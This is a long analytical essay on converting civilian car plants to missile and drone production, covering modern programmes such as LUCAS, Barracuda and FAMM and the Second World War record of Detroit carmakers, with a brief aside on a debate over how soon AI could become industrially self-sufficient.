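Experienced producers have an advantage because their workers know things that drawings leave out, such as which machine drifts out of adjustment, what a bad batch looks like and which setting prevents a particular fault. After visiting Ford's Rouge complex in Detroit, a writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that machinery and money achieve little without people who can build and repair weapons.

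The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a broader version of this argument in an Asterisk debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems. They debated self-sufficient AI, meaning AI with enough robots, mines, power stations and factories to keep expanding if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not exist within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20.

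Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip plants. The reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know how to keep a specific machine working. Other industries would have the same problem to some degree. An AI that had read every manual would still lack much of the knowledge it needed.

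Cotra replies that AI companies could train their systems on this practical knowledge, since automating the work would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI might not need the training. It could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The second reply is less convincing for rocket motors than for most products. Trial and error works quickly when each attempt is short and a failure does little harm, but a batch of propellant has to be mixed, cured and tested, and a mistake can destroy the building. Better AI might need fewer attempts, but each would still take nearly as long. The first reply depends on access to the people who know how to make propellant. They work for a few companies, which might not want to record what they know for a future competitor. Still, Anduril's success with its nozzle supplier shows that know-how can move between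 firms when engineers teach it in person.

Lee's other argument is that a working prototype is a long way from mass production. Six years before the debate, Lee visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch on a university campus. The robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee cannot say exactly why, but suspects a combination of reliability, repair costs and thin profits. Lee sees a similar delay at Waymo, which has working driverless taxis but needs years to expand its fleet and win approvals. Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for humanoid robots draws on these examples.

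Cotra answers that thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots already exist, and that poor control limits them more than their bodies do. Cotra asks whether, if AI solved the control problem and production were already doubling every year, the sensible forecast would be to extend the trend. Lee agrees that growth becomes predictable once manufacturing has started to scale, but says nobody can predict when a machine will become reliable enough for that to happen.

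Much of Lee's case concerns obstacles that matter less in wartime. A government will buy missiles whether or not they are profitable, and repair costs hardly matter for a weapon used once. But approvals matter at least as much for weapons as for civilian products, and reliability matters more, because a missile gets only one chance to work. Lee also grants that an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can replace them. A converted factory would still have its human workers, so it would need only this easier kind of help from AI.

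### If the missile can change

These arguments are strongest when the weapon's design is fixed. A factory that has to make today's Patriot interceptor needs that missile's seeker and motor, and every approval required for them. But the shortage of parts is partly a result of design. McGinn and Dilts write that the most advanced American missiles take 25 to 51 months to manufacture, and that their designers aimed for performance rather than production at scale.

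Planned delivery times are much shorter for cheaper designs. The budget documents that McGinn and Dilts examined allow 34 months between a contract for Tomahawk cruise missiles and the first delivery. Anduril signed a framework agreement in May 2026 for a cheaper cruise missile, the ground-launched Barracuda-500M, and expects to deliver the first 1,000 during 2027, 8 to 19 months after signing. Both figures are plans, and Anduril's agreement is not yet a contract, so the real gap may be smaller. The LUCAS one-way attack drone, which American engineers copied from an Iranian design, took 18 months to develop and costs $55,000. The United States has already used it in combat against Iran, though full assessments of its performance remain secret.

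Established suppliers are also changing their designs to get around shortages. Lockheed has announced a Patriot interceptor that it expects to cost less than half as much as the current one. Ursa Major vice president Bill Murray told Breaking Defense that the company plans to use fewer propellant ingredients across its range of motors, and prefers composite cases because steel ones are so hard to obtain. Designers of some other weapons can avoid solid rocket motors altogether.

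None of this shows that car plants will make the new missiles. McGinn and Dilts expect the companies behind these missiles to need more factory capacity of their own, steadier funding and relief from parts shortages. A simpler missile may just be quicker to produce in a new plant, and it still has to be good enough for the job. The case for new plants is strongest for interceptors, because a cheap cruise missile can hit some of the Tomahawk's targets but cannot stop a ballistic missile. The Army wants an interceptor that costs less than $1 million and planned its first live-fire demonstrations for autumn 2026, so there is no production record yet to compare with the Patriot's.

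## The view that the weapon should change to fit the factory

John Ferrari, a retired US Army general, told the New York Times in April 2026 that enlisting carmakers would fail unless the Pentagon fitted its requirements to the machines they already have. A requirement is anything the military insists a weapon must do, such as fly a given distance or work at a given temperature. Each requirement rules out some materials, parts and processes, and a long enough list leaves only factories built for that weapon able to make it. Ferrari's argument implies that the Pentagon would need to start instead from what civilian factories can make in quantity, and accept the best weapon they can produce.

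The most detailed case for changing weapons to fit factories comes from Anduril, a company that sells such weapons. Its chief strategy officer presented the case to a House committee in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose* (Brose, 2024). Brose said that Ford could build B-24 bombers in the 1940s because they resembled commercial products, but that its Detroit plant could never produce today's B-21. In Brose's view, the F-35 fighter, destroyers and the Tomahawk missile also cannot be adapted for mass production, because their designers built in limits on production from the start. Brose compared the JASSM-ER, an air-launched cruise missile that Lockheed Martin makes at a rate of 525 a year for $1.35 million each, with the cars from a Tesla plant that makes four to five thousand a week at $37,000 each. Design explains only part of that gap, because Tesla also spreads its costs over far more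 units.

### What the designer can change, and the price

A tolerance is the error a drawing allows in a part's size. Tight tolerances require better machines, slower cutting and more inspection, so loosening them lets more workshops make the part and means fewer parts are rejected. The finished weapons then vary more and lose some range and accuracy.

Using common materials lets companies that have never worked for the military become suppliers. When Anduril built a test missile for the US Air Force, it replaced the usual cast-metal fuel tank with one made by a process used for large toys, and it formed the airframe in a heated press like those used for fibreglass bathtubs. Brose said that bathtub makers could therefore join the supply chain, and that the result was durable enough to meet the requirements. Cheaper materials are usually heavier for the same strength or tolerate less heat,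 so the designer gives up speed, range or payload, and may also have to give up the special materials that hide an aircraft from radar.

Using commercial engines and electronics saves the most time, because their makers already produce them in volume. But they tend to withstand jamming, extreme temperatures and years in storage less well than military ones, and a commercial supplier may stop making a component that the military still wants. For air defence, Brose proposes buying more sensors, each less capable than a military one, and using software to combine what they detect.

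Weapons with fewer parts and simpler joints can be built by a wider range of workers. For its Fury uncrewed fighter, Anduril chose mechanical fasteners, which need no special training, over complex bonding. It also simplified the landing gear. But fasteners usually add weight, and simpler landing gear may limit where an aircraft can land.

Some parts have to come from specialists however the weapon is designed. Anduril's plan for a giant general-purpose factory leaves out explosives and propellants, so the shortage of rocket motors can still delay the finished weapon. A ground-launched missile usually needs a solid rocket booster. Designers can avoid that bottleneck by dropping the missile from an aircraft or, with some drones, launching from a catapult, but this ties the weapon to an aircraft or to a lighter, slower design.

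### LUCAS and the government-owned design

LUCAS is a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself when it hits its target. SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company, developed it from Iran's Shahed-136. Laird (2026) writes in *From Red Sea Defense to Epic Fury* that the drone is suited to production by several manufacturers at civilian rates because its engine and electronics are commercial grade. DefenseScoop gave its range as 500 miles in *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut*. The drone may cost less than the $55,000 quoted earlier, since Reuters reporters Stone, Jeans and Roulette (2026) put the price at about $35,000. Even the higher figure is about a twenty-fifth of the price Brose gave for a JASSM-ER.

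The drone went from its first public showing in July 2025 to combat in under eight months, though the Pentagon had been developing it well before the showing, according to The Washington Times (2026). It was also an unusually easy case. Laird notes that the engineers started from a captured drone with known performance, and that the Pentagon used its rapid-prototyping powers to avoid the normal requirements process, which can take five to ten years. A designer can't count on finding an enemy weapon that already suits cheap production.

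Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026) recounts that American forces first fired LUCAS at Iran on February 28, 2026, alongside Tomahawks. In Laird's description, waves of cheap drones make the defenders fire their missiles and reveal their radars, and more expensive weapons then attack what the drones have exposed. Officials called the drone indispensable, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, declined to tell DefenseScoop which targets it had hit. The combat record shows that the drone was usable, but without a hit rate we can tell little about how well it worked.

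It is also unclear how many the United States had. Michael said in March that LUCAS had not reached full-rate production and that the numbers were "in the dozens". Senator Jack Reed had already spoken of hundreds of one-way attack drones in the first days of the war, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). Laird reported that hundreds to low thousands were planned or already used. Michael may have meant the remaining stock, which would reconcile some of these figures. By any of them, US output was tiny compared with Russia's. One factory in Yelabuga makes up to 5,500 drones of the related Geran series a month, according to FlightGlobal. Drones of this type evidently suit mass production, but the output of a Russian drone factory doesn't prove that a car plant could match it.

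The US government owns the LUCAS design, so it could hire several manufacturers at once, although Stone and colleagues found that SpektreWorks still held the manufacturing contracts in March. Later that month, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported plans for mass production. *Pentagon in Talks With GM and Ford to Mass-Produce Military Drones* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that officials have also considered having carmakers build the drone from the Pentagon's design. This arrangement would come closest to what Ferrari asks for, but the November talks with carmakers were about parts for drone companies and had produced no final deals.

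Government ownership of a design removes the need to buy or negotiate the rights from the original maker, but a second factory may still need to alter the design. Altman (2026) reported in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* that in November 2026 the Pentagon gave Machina Labs, a California robotics company, $9 million to prove that its robots could build LUCAS drones in small containerised factories near the front. Machina has to develop and qualify a metal airframe made by its own process, according to Singsit (2026) in *Machina to develop airframe for US Military's LUCAS-class drones*. This applies Ferrari's principle on a small scale. The drawback is that someone has to test the airframe again each time it changes to suit a new set of machines. If ten factories each made their own version, the Pentagon would also have ten sets of spares and ten possible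 faults to trace.

### Barracuda's assembly claims

Anduril's Barracuda is a family of small jet-powered cruise missiles. Sandboxx News' *Anduril’s new cruise missile concept could be a boon for American airpower* reported the company's initial claim that, compared with "competing solutions", each missile took half as long to produce, required 95 percent fewer tools, had half as many parts and cost 30 percent less on average. A comparison with competitors in general is hard to check, but Anduril's later claims were more specific. In an announcement carried by ASDNews in May 2026, it said that workers could assemble the ground-launched Barracuda-500M in 30 hours with ten common hand tools, and that 70 percent of its components were commodity products.

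*AFRL Certifies Anduril’s Barracuda-M as Open Systems Architecture Compliant* (Satam, 2026) reports that Barracuda-M passed a four-day check by the Air Force's research laboratory for compliance with the service's open-architecture standard, which makes it easier to swap components and software. Compliance may help Anduril change suppliers, but this independent check doesn't confirm the assembly time or the price. Forecast International's *Barracuda-500M Affordable Cruise Missiles at Scale* (2026) gives a reported price of around $200,000.

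If the 30 hours are labour hours, building 5,000 missiles a year would take 150,000 hours, the work of about 80 full-time employees. A car plant's thousands of assembly workers would therefore add very little. Civilian industry could contribute more by making the commodity parts, which existing suppliers can do without clearing out an assembly line.

Anduril has in fact chosen new plants for the final product. It spent more than $40 million on a 115,000-square-foot factory in Southern California that opened in early 2026, and it plans to move production to Arsenal-1, a site in Ohio that will cost nearly $1 billion. The company and the government have put another $133 million into its rocket motor plant in Mississippi. Anduril says the California factory took about a year, which is roughly half the time that Denain and Rivière allow for a new Western plant. A simple weapon thus strengthens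 the case for conversion because more existing factories could make it, but also weakens that case because a new factory for it is quicker to set up.

Anduril's promised production rates have changed. In October 2025 the company said it had the infrastructure to reach as many as 5,000 Barracuda-500s a year by the end of 2026, according to Overt Defense's *Anduril Successfully Tests Prototype Surface-Launched Barracuda-500 Missile* (2025). By May 2026 it was promising the capacity to support "high single-digit thousands" by the same date. The May agreement for the ground-launched version sets a minimum of only 3,000 over three years. That minimum reflects orders rather than capacity, so it doesn't break Anduril's promise, but it does leave the claim of mass production untested.

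### The Air Force's low-cost cruise missiles

The largest planned purchase is the Air Force's Family of Affordable Mass Missiles (FAMM), which includes missiles carried under fighters and bombers and missiles dropped from cargo aircraft on pallets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s 5-Year Plan* gives the budget, from which the average price can be calculated.

| Budget year | Missiles | Planned spending | Average per missile |
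|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,000 | $355 million | $355,000 |
| 2028 | 5,300 | $1.85 billion | $349,000 |
| 2029 | 5,920 | $2.3 billion | $389,000 |
| 2030 | 7,700 | $4.03 billion | $523,000 |
| 2031 | 7,990 | $4.13 billion | $517,000 |

These averages are well below the $1.5 million that the magazine gives for a JASSM-ER, but an earlier Pentagon programme had aimed for $100,000. They may overstate the price of the basic missile. According to DefenseScoop's *Wilsbach* (2026), the 2027 request also includes $55 million for a longer-range version and some money to expand factories. Even so, the average rises as output grows, although mass production should lower it.

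Longer range is a likely reason. The Air Force has asked industry about a version that flies more than 1,200 miles at 537 mph or faster, receives course updates in flight and hits moving ships. It also wants the same missile to fit fighters, bombers, cargo pallets, Navy ships and Army launchers. Brose had blamed the cost of older weapons on the government's habit of adding every conceivable requirement. The new list suggests the habit could return even in a programme meant to make missiles cheap, which would undo the advantage Ferrari wants.

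In July 2026 the Pentagon signed framework agreements for FAMM with Anduril, CoAspire and Zone 5 Technologies. The agreements run for up to seven years at fixed prices with minimum quantities, but each company still needs individual contracts (Quwa, *Pentagon Signs Multiyear FAMM Framework Deals with Anduril, CoAspire and Zone 5*, 2026). The missiles must also pass validation first. The Pentagon intends to split its orders among all the companies that qualify and give more to those that keep to schedule (Trevithick, *USAF Plans To Buy 28,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Five Years*, 2026). This keeps several production lines open, each for its own company's missile. If one company falls behind, the Pentagon can only order more of a different missile, whereas with a government-owned design it could move the work to another factory.

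Production was due to begin in September, and Airforce Technology expected the first deliveries in 2027. A separate plan covers 10,000 ground-launched missiles by 2029. One of the FAMM designs, Zone 5's Rusty Dagger, has already gone to Ukraine under an older programme, ERAM, but Trevithick could not establish in July whether Ukrainian forces were using it. Defense Daily's *USAF Looks To Start Building Family Of Affordable Mass Missiles In September* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Coons asked the Air Force's chief of staff in June what the service had learned from ERAM's use there.

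### Small warheads and heavy losses

The Barracuda-500M carries a payload of 100 pounds. The JASSM can carry a 1,000-pound warhead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Budget Plan Seeks to Boost Munitions*. Matching that weight would take ten Barracudas, which at the reported $200,000 each would cost $2 million, more than one JASSM-ER. Ten small warheads can hit ten separate radars or launchers, but they can't replace one large warhead against a bunker or a bridge. The saving depends on how many targets are soft enough for the smaller weapon, and a military that uses it for those can keep its large missiles for the rest.

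Interception is the more serious problem for slow, simple weapons. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told senators that an enemy will use up its best defences against a large attack and that "eventually we're going to get some through". Whether such weapons are a bargain depends on the share that gets through, because the cost per arriving weapon is the unit price divided by that share.

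Suppose defenders stop 90 percent of LUCAS drones. At $35,000 each, it takes ten drones and $350,000 to get one to its target. If defenders stop 98 percent, it takes 50 drones and $1.75 million, more than the price of a JASSM-ER, although defenders would shoot down some of those too. These percentages are invented, and public information about the Iran campaign doesn't include real ones. To land 1,000 drones a year against the stronger defence, industry would have to make 50,000, so losses to defenders can cancel the whole advantage of a design that is easy to produce.

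Wilsbach's reply works best when defenders have only expensive missiles. A Patriot interceptor costs $4 million to $7 million, according to FlightGlobal, which is more than a hundred times as much as LUCAS. But armies are already testing cheaper defences, including interceptor drones, and these will let defenders afford to shoot down a larger share of incoming weapons.

Jamming is easier to address without changing the factory, because some of the remedies are software. In written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the Pentagon adviser Owen West said that manufacturers would have to develop their products further because later rounds of the Pentagon's small-drone competition would disrupt communications and navigation. Protecting a drone from jamming can also require components that commercial suppliers don't make, which brings back some of the cost and delay that the simple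 design avoided.

### Weapons that resist redesign

Brose accepts that the United States still needs submarines, crewed fighters and other complex weapons, and wants cheaper ones to supplement them. A simpler machine can sometimes take over part of a complex weapon's job. In Anduril's Dive undersea drones, water fills most of the hull, and only the computer, navigation equipment and other core components sit in small pressure vessels. The hull can therefore use cheaper materials and processes. This is possible because nobody is aboard, but the drone lacks a submarine's large weapon load and the judgement of its crew.

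Interceptors leave less room for such trade-offs. A cruise missile that arrives late or slightly off course may still be useful, but an interceptor that is too slow for a ballistic missile will miss it, even if several are fired. The redesign argument does apply to interceptors for slow drones, since a cheap one only has to be somewhat faster than its target. Civilian factories could therefore help make interceptors to replace the Patriots that armies now fire at drones, while specialist plants make the Patriots needed against ballistic missiles.

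### Testing a new design

A redesigned weapon loses the old one's approvals. The first FAMM missiles will go to development, integration with aircraft and flight tests, an Air Force spokesperson told DefenseScoop, so combat units will not have any to fire as soon as production starts. Advocates answer that a cheap, uncrewed weapon can tolerate more failures than an expensive one. Michael told senators in May that trying LUCAS in the war zone had sped up its development and adoption as a regular programme (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026).

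That answer holds for a drone that takes off from a truck, because the main loss in a failed launch is the drone. It is weaker for a missile carried under a fighter's wing, where a bad separation can kill the pilot. The launcher therefore affects both which parts the weapon needs and how much testing the military can sensibly skip.

Redesigning a weapon can also use up the time saved by converting a factory. LUCAS took 18 months to develop, even though its engineers had a working drone to copy. By the earlier estimate, using an existing factory instead of a new one saves 14 to 18 months. A government that waited for an emergency before redesigning a weapon could lose all of that time, unless engineers prepared the factory during the design work. It would do better to have tested designs ready beforehand or to find a much faster way of designing them, perhaps with AI.

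A weapon designed faster would still need to be tested. Barracuda's pallet-launched version first flew successfully in September 2024, and Anduril says its variants share about 90 percent of their parts, according to Defense Daily. In July 2026 the version for fighters and bombers was still several months from its first ground and flight tests.

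## What Detroit's car plants contributed in the Second World War

Detroit is the precedent people cite most often for converting factories to weapons production. American carmakers built well over half of the country's aircraft engines during the war, and Ford assembled thousands of heavy bombers. But most of the engines came from new plants, and so did Ford's bombers, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. To see what conversion achieved, we have to separate the output of converted car plants from that of the new arms plants that carmakers ran.

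### Reuther's plan for the idle half of the industry

Walter Reuther directed the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers union. In December 1940, a year before the United States entered the war, he proposed that car plants build 500 fighter planes a day after six months of preparation. Philip Murray, president of the CIO, a federation of unions, sent the plan to President Roosevelt. The text survives in Wayne State University's *Reuther Plan; FDR Library and National Archives Files* (1940).

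Reuther claimed that carmakers used only half of their capacity. He estimated that they could make eight million cars a year if every plant kept its best hourly rate for two shifts a day all year. In practice the industry ran at 80 to 90 percent of its potential for a few months and then slowed down, and many plants closed for a time. By the same measure, Dodge had used about 36 percent of its capacity in the last model year and Nash about 17 percent. Much of the spare capacity was therefore idle time on machines that were busy in other months. Reuther wanted to spread car production evenly over the year, so that fewer machines could make the same number of cars and the rest could make aircraft.

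Reuther argued that the new aircraft plants then planned would mostly duplicate machines Detroit already had. He wanted carmakers to make new dies, jigs and fixtures for their existing machines and add a few special machines. He thought this would take six months, compared with at least 18 for a new plant. Postponing the next car models by six months would free 12,000 to 15,000 skilled workers to make the tooling. Workers would assemble the engines in a disused Hupmobile plant, and a board of nine people from government, management and labor would divide the parts among the factories. The first few thousand planes might not fully meet performance standards, but they could be used for training.

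In a radio address on December 28, 1940, Reuther warned that the new Packard and Ford engine factories would produce nothing until the autumn of 1942 (*Speeches; Aircraft Production*).

### The objections

Carmakers called the plan technically unsound, and they did not want a union helping to run their factories. Aircraft makers doubted that anyone could mass-produce planes like cars, and they had long opposed giving aircraft work to possible competitors. Both groups had something to lose, but William Knudsen, a former General Motors president who was organising defence production for the government, raised a better objection, which was that the greatest need was for bombers. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* supports him. The country already had enough capacity for fighters or could easily add it, and making 500 a day would have used up resources that the bombers needed.

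Other critics doubted that the carmakers' machines were suited to aircraft work. The union's research department collected their objections in January 1941. A car engine produced about 100 horsepower and a fighter's engine well over 1,000, so one newspaper expected that the machines would have to be rebuilt down to their bases. The carmakers' forging hammers struck a 12,000-pound blow, but aircraft engine parts required 40,000 pounds. The plan was also estimated to require a million workers.

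Reuther answered doubts about precision by pointing out that Cadillac was already making difficult parts for the Allison aircraft engine on retooled car machinery. It was harder to answer the objection that machining took up only a small part of the hours spent on a plane. If most of the work on an airframe is riveting and assembly, putting idle lathes to use does little to speed it up. Engines suited the car plants better because they consist largely of machined parts, and the government first brought carmakers into aircraft work to make engines.

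### The debate with General Motors

Reuther debated the plan with C. E. Wilson, the president of General Motors, before about 100 journalists on March 31, 1942. Carmakers had stopped making passenger cars two months earlier, so they argued partly about whether the industry should have acted sooner. The transcript is in Wayne State University's *Debate; Reuther Plan ‑ WPR and C.E. Wilson* (1942).

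Wilson complained that Reuther's plan did not specify the plane. It left open the engine's power and whether air or liquid would cool it, so an engineer could not have worked out which machines were suited to building the plane. The armed services wanted 35 to 40 types of aircraft. By Wilson's count, Reuther's 500 a day of a single fighter exceeded the President's 1943 target for all types combined. Wilson also said that very few of the big car-body presses, which Reuther had counted among the industry's most valuable idle equipment, could make wings and fuselages.

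Reuther replied that the services were already cutting the number of types, and blamed the carmakers for planning separately. The industry's largest tool and die shop had stood partly idle while Ford's bomber work waited for dies. Ford, Chrysler and General Motors were also about to put different engines in the M4 tank. Each engine suited the company that made it, but the variety would complicate the Army's repairs. Wilson thought the Army should choose among the engines and pointed out that Ford's had only just gone into a tank for testing.

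A technical editor in the audience, who had toured the engine plants, disputed that car plants and aircraft engine plants had duplicate machines. Both might have a "crankshaft lathe", the editor said, but these were different machines with the same name. Reuther had already listed the machines in Ford's new aircraft engine plant, and by his count 85 percent were of kinds that car plants had and could retool. Crankshaft lathes were among the other 15 percent, because an aircraft crankshaft was too big for a car plant's lathe to turn.

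### How many machines carried over

Earlier estimates had been much lower, especially the carmakers' own.

| Who made the estimate | Share | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Carmakers, around the time of the plan | 10 to 15 percent | Their machine tools, for munitions of any kind |
| Machine-tool makers and union leaders, same period | 50 percent | The same |
| Reuther, March 1942 | 85 percent | Machines in one aircraft engine plant that matched kinds used for cars |
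| Result, June 1942 | 66 percent | The car industry's machine tools in use for war work |

The carmakers were clearly too pessimistic, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* suggests that they were "inclined to minimize the possibilities". But the 66 percent figure does not show that Reuther's plan would have worked. It counts machines making anything for the war, including military trucks, which a car plant could produce with little change. It also shows only that a machine was in use, not how long the plant had waited for the new machines that went beside it.

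Reuther had also promised the aircraft without any cut in car production. The official history doubts that such a large programme was possible without one, and the 66 percent came only after the government had stopped car production.

### Why carmakers built new plants

In October 1940 Knudsen asked the carmakers to produce bomber parts with their existing plants and tools. But in January 1941 the government decided not to restrict car production for the first half of the year, and the larger companies then got approval for new plants and machines instead, by arguing that they needed them for aircraft work. By then officials could see that no company would convert and give up its place in the car market unless all its rivals converted too. Buick and Studebaker both took engine contracts on the understanding that they would build new factories.

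General Oliver Echols of the Air Corps was unhappy about this. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler could have subcontracted work to smaller carmakers such as Willys-Overland and Graham-Paige, which had idle plants and machines. Part of the reason for building new plants was therefore commercial, as the companies were protecting a profitable business in a country still at peace. This makes their decision to build less useful as evidence of what their old factories could do.

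The government restricted car production in stages, mainly to save materials. In 1939 the car industry had used 18 percent of the country's steel, half of its rubber and nearly 10 percent of its aluminium. In May 1941 the government ordered a 20 percent cut for the model year starting in August, and by late August it had agreed with the industry on a cut of 43.4 percent. After Pearl Harbor it stopped all production of passenger cars and light trucks from the end of January 1942. By June the industry had finished most of its conversion, close to the six months Reuther had allowed. But Reuther had promised 500 planes a day after six months, and most of the new plants supplying the Army Air Forces did not reach full operation until 1943.

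The government provided 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945, usually by building a plant and leasing it to a company. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler received more than $922 million in government money to expand for aircraft work, and General Motors received more than any aircraft company. Floor space for making aircraft, engines and propellers grew from 13 million square feet at the start of 1940 to 175 million at the end of 1943.

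About 61 percent of the money the Army Air Forces spent on plants went to machinery and equipment, and 35 percent went to buildings. By that measure, reusing an existing building would have saved roughly a third of the cost of a plant, while reusing the machines would have saved more.

### What came out of the converted plants

The official history does not divide the carmakers' output between converted and new plants, but it gives enough detail to do so roughly for each product.

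Military vehicles were the easiest munitions for the industry to make because they required little or no conversion. Vehicles and their parts made up more than 70 percent of the industry's munitions by value in 1940 and more than 56 percent in 1941. This output therefore provides almost no evidence about converting a truck plant to make missiles.

Aircraft parts are better evidence of conversion, because carmakers largely made them in existing plants, though the government helped pay to refit some. Subcontractors, most of them carmakers, made about 30 percent of American airframes by weight. Chrysler, Hudson and General Motors' Fisher Body division were among the main suppliers. In May 1942 James Kindelberger, the president of the aircraft maker North American, complained that carmakers were a "bottleneck" in supplying these parts. He had reason to say so as a competitor, but the official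 history also describes a slow start, followed by a good record. Other car-industry plants turned to smaller products. The body maker Briggs made gun turrets, General Motors' Frigidaire division made propellers, and some parts plants made guns.

Only two carmakers, Ford and General Motors, assembled complete aircraft on a large scale. General Motors' Eastern Aircraft division used converted plants at Linden and Trenton in New Jersey to build many planes for the Navy under licence. Eastern is the best example of a car company making a whole existing weapon in its old factories. In October 1940 the Air Corps had judged that car plants lacked the floor space and clearance to assemble aircraft without extensive alterations. Eastern built single-engine carrier planes, so the lack of space was probably less of a problem than it would have been for a four-engine bomber.

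Aircraft engines were the carmakers' greatest contribution, and new plants made most of them. Ford built an engine plant next to its Rouge complex for more than $20 million. Chrysler's Dodge division ran one in Chicago that cost $173 million and had as much floor space as the whole American aircraft engine industry had at the start of 1941. Packard instead made Rolls-Royce Merlin engines in a previously unused Detroit plant. Reuther said in December 1940 that Packard had just finished pouring concrete for its engine factory, so even this conversion seems to have involved a lot of construction.

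According to the official history, the car industry supplied the aircraft programme with managers and engineers and, "to a lesser extent", with machinery and factories. This fits the record of what carmakers produced, since their skills were useful in almost any plant but their old plants did best with vehicles, parts and small aircraft.

### Two new plants that carmakers ran

Chrysler's tank factory near Detroit shows how quickly a carmaker could go from nothing to a finished tank. The government agreed a $53.5 million contract with the company in August 1940, with work to begin within 13 months, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *American Tanks*, a newspaper report from that month. Chrysler finished its first tank, a pilot model, on April 12, 1941, and delivered it to the Army on April 24, according to a photograph caption in the Detroit 1967 collection. The first tank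 took eight months, about as long as a modern carmaker needs to retool an existing plant for a different car.

A new factory doesn't always take long to produce its first weapon, though one pilot tank is not mass production. Chrysler's factory needed more than 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special jigs and fixtures. Chrysler went on to make 22,234 tanks there, according to The American Automobile Industry in World War Two's *Detroit Tank Arsenal Photos*.

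Willow Run, Ford's bomber plant in Michigan, was much slower. The Air Corps brought Ford into B-24 production around the end of 1940. The original plan was for Ford to make 100 sets of parts a month for other companies to assemble. In 1941 the government enlarged the plan to 150 sets and 200 complete bombers a month. Ford delivered its first complete bomber in September 1942, about 20 months after the original decision. Monthly production peaked at 428 bombers in August 1944, nearly two years later.

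Ford delivered 6,791 complete B-24s, but only 1,315 of them before 1944. In September 1943 the Army's Materiel Command lost confidence in Ford's schedules and seriously suggested that the government take over management of the Willow Run plant. The next year Willow Run produced a greater weight of airframes than any other plant in the country, and in its best month it made half as much as the entire German aircraft industry had in its own best month. Some aircraft makers still asked whether another company could have done the same sooner and for less money.

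John Ferrari, the retired general who wants weapons to suit existing factories, has claimed that the B-24 was designed for machinery Ford already owned. The official history contradicts this. Consolidated, an aircraft company, designed the B-24, and the Air Corps was willing to let foreign governments order it by March 1940, well before Ford joined the programme. Ford then built it in a new, publicly financed plant and had great difficulty adapting the bomber to mass production. The case still supports Ferrari's general argument, because it shows what can happen when a carmaker has to build a weapon someone else designed for different methods.

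### Design changes and fixed tooling

Ford's production method depended on dedicated tooling, but the government kept changing the B-24. Each change required slow, expensive alterations to the assembly line, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. If engineers moved a bracket, for example, Ford might have to rework the die that formed the panel, the fixture that held it and the riveters' instructions. A traditional aircraft factory, where skilled workers fitted each plane largely by hand, could make a small change more cheaply, but it could never have built 428 bombers in a month.

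Manufacturers asked the government to freeze its designs. Another chapter of the official history, hosted by ibiblio, describes how the Air Corps considered building its programme around a few proven models but found that it could not. American aircraft fought in too many climates and against too many kinds of opposition for one version to suffice. Reuther's plan had the same weakness, since it relied on making one standard fighter in enormous numbers. According to the official history, freezing the 1940 models on that scale might have been disastrous.

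The Army compromised by letting factories build a standard version of a plane and making many of the changes afterwards. It paid more than $75 million for 19 modification centres, where workers adapted finished planes for particular uses. This kept some of the changes off the assembly line but added work after the planes had left it. Factories still had to retool for later models, and new tooling for a single plant could cost more than $18 million, even when the plant needed no new building.

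The same choice is harder with modern drones if enemy jamming forces changes to their electronics every few weeks. A car plant with dedicated tooling is better suited to making the parts that stay the same, such as motors or airframes, than the electronics.

### More output from plants already at work

Besides the new and converted plants, existing factories supplied extra aircraft by learning to make more with the workers and machines they had. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, found that American aircraft plants became more productive during the war when government orders rose. The gains came mainly in plants already close to their limits.

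It is hard to show that orders caused the improvement, because the government gave more work to plants it expected to perform well. Ilzetzki therefore gauged demand by the production of the same broad class of aircraft, such as bombers or fighters, at all the other plants in the country. Military strategy largely determined how many bombers the country wanted, so a rise at the other plants indicated higher demand that had little to do with how well any one plant was run.

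An earlier version, Ilzetzki (2023), estimates that an extra 1 percent of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent in the average plant. Productivity in the plants using their capacity most heavily grew 60 to 100 percent more in the following year than in the others. These plants were more likely to replace custom work with production lines. They shifted about 10 percent of their production hours to feeder plants in the six months after a rise in orders, and they did more to prevent absenteeism and quitting.

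A government could take this as an argument for placing large orders with its existing arms makers before converting anything. The outsourcing also suggests that converted factories could make parts for busy arms plants, which have good reason to teach them how. But the aircraft industry of 1940 still built planes largely by hand, so it had much to gain from mass production. A missile plant that already uses modern methods may have less room to improve, and better methods won't help much if it is waiting for rocket motors.

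### How much time conversion saved

The Army Air Forces in World War II gives average times for several ways of adding capacity.

| Project | Average time to full production |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 months, with the first acceptable plane after 18 |
| Aircraft plant switched to a different plane | 28 months |
| New aircraft engine plant | 23 months |
| Car engine plant converted to aircraft engines | About 23 months |
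| Aircraft plant expanded to make more of the same | 21 months |

Converting a car engine plant was hardly any quicker than building a new engine plant, because making the special machinery took about as long as building the factory. The argument over how many machines could be reused therefore mattered less than either side expected. Even if Reuther was right that 85 percent of them could be, the plant still had to wait for the other 15 percent. Reusing machines saved money and reduced the load on the overloaded machine-tool makers, but it did not allow full production to start much sooner.

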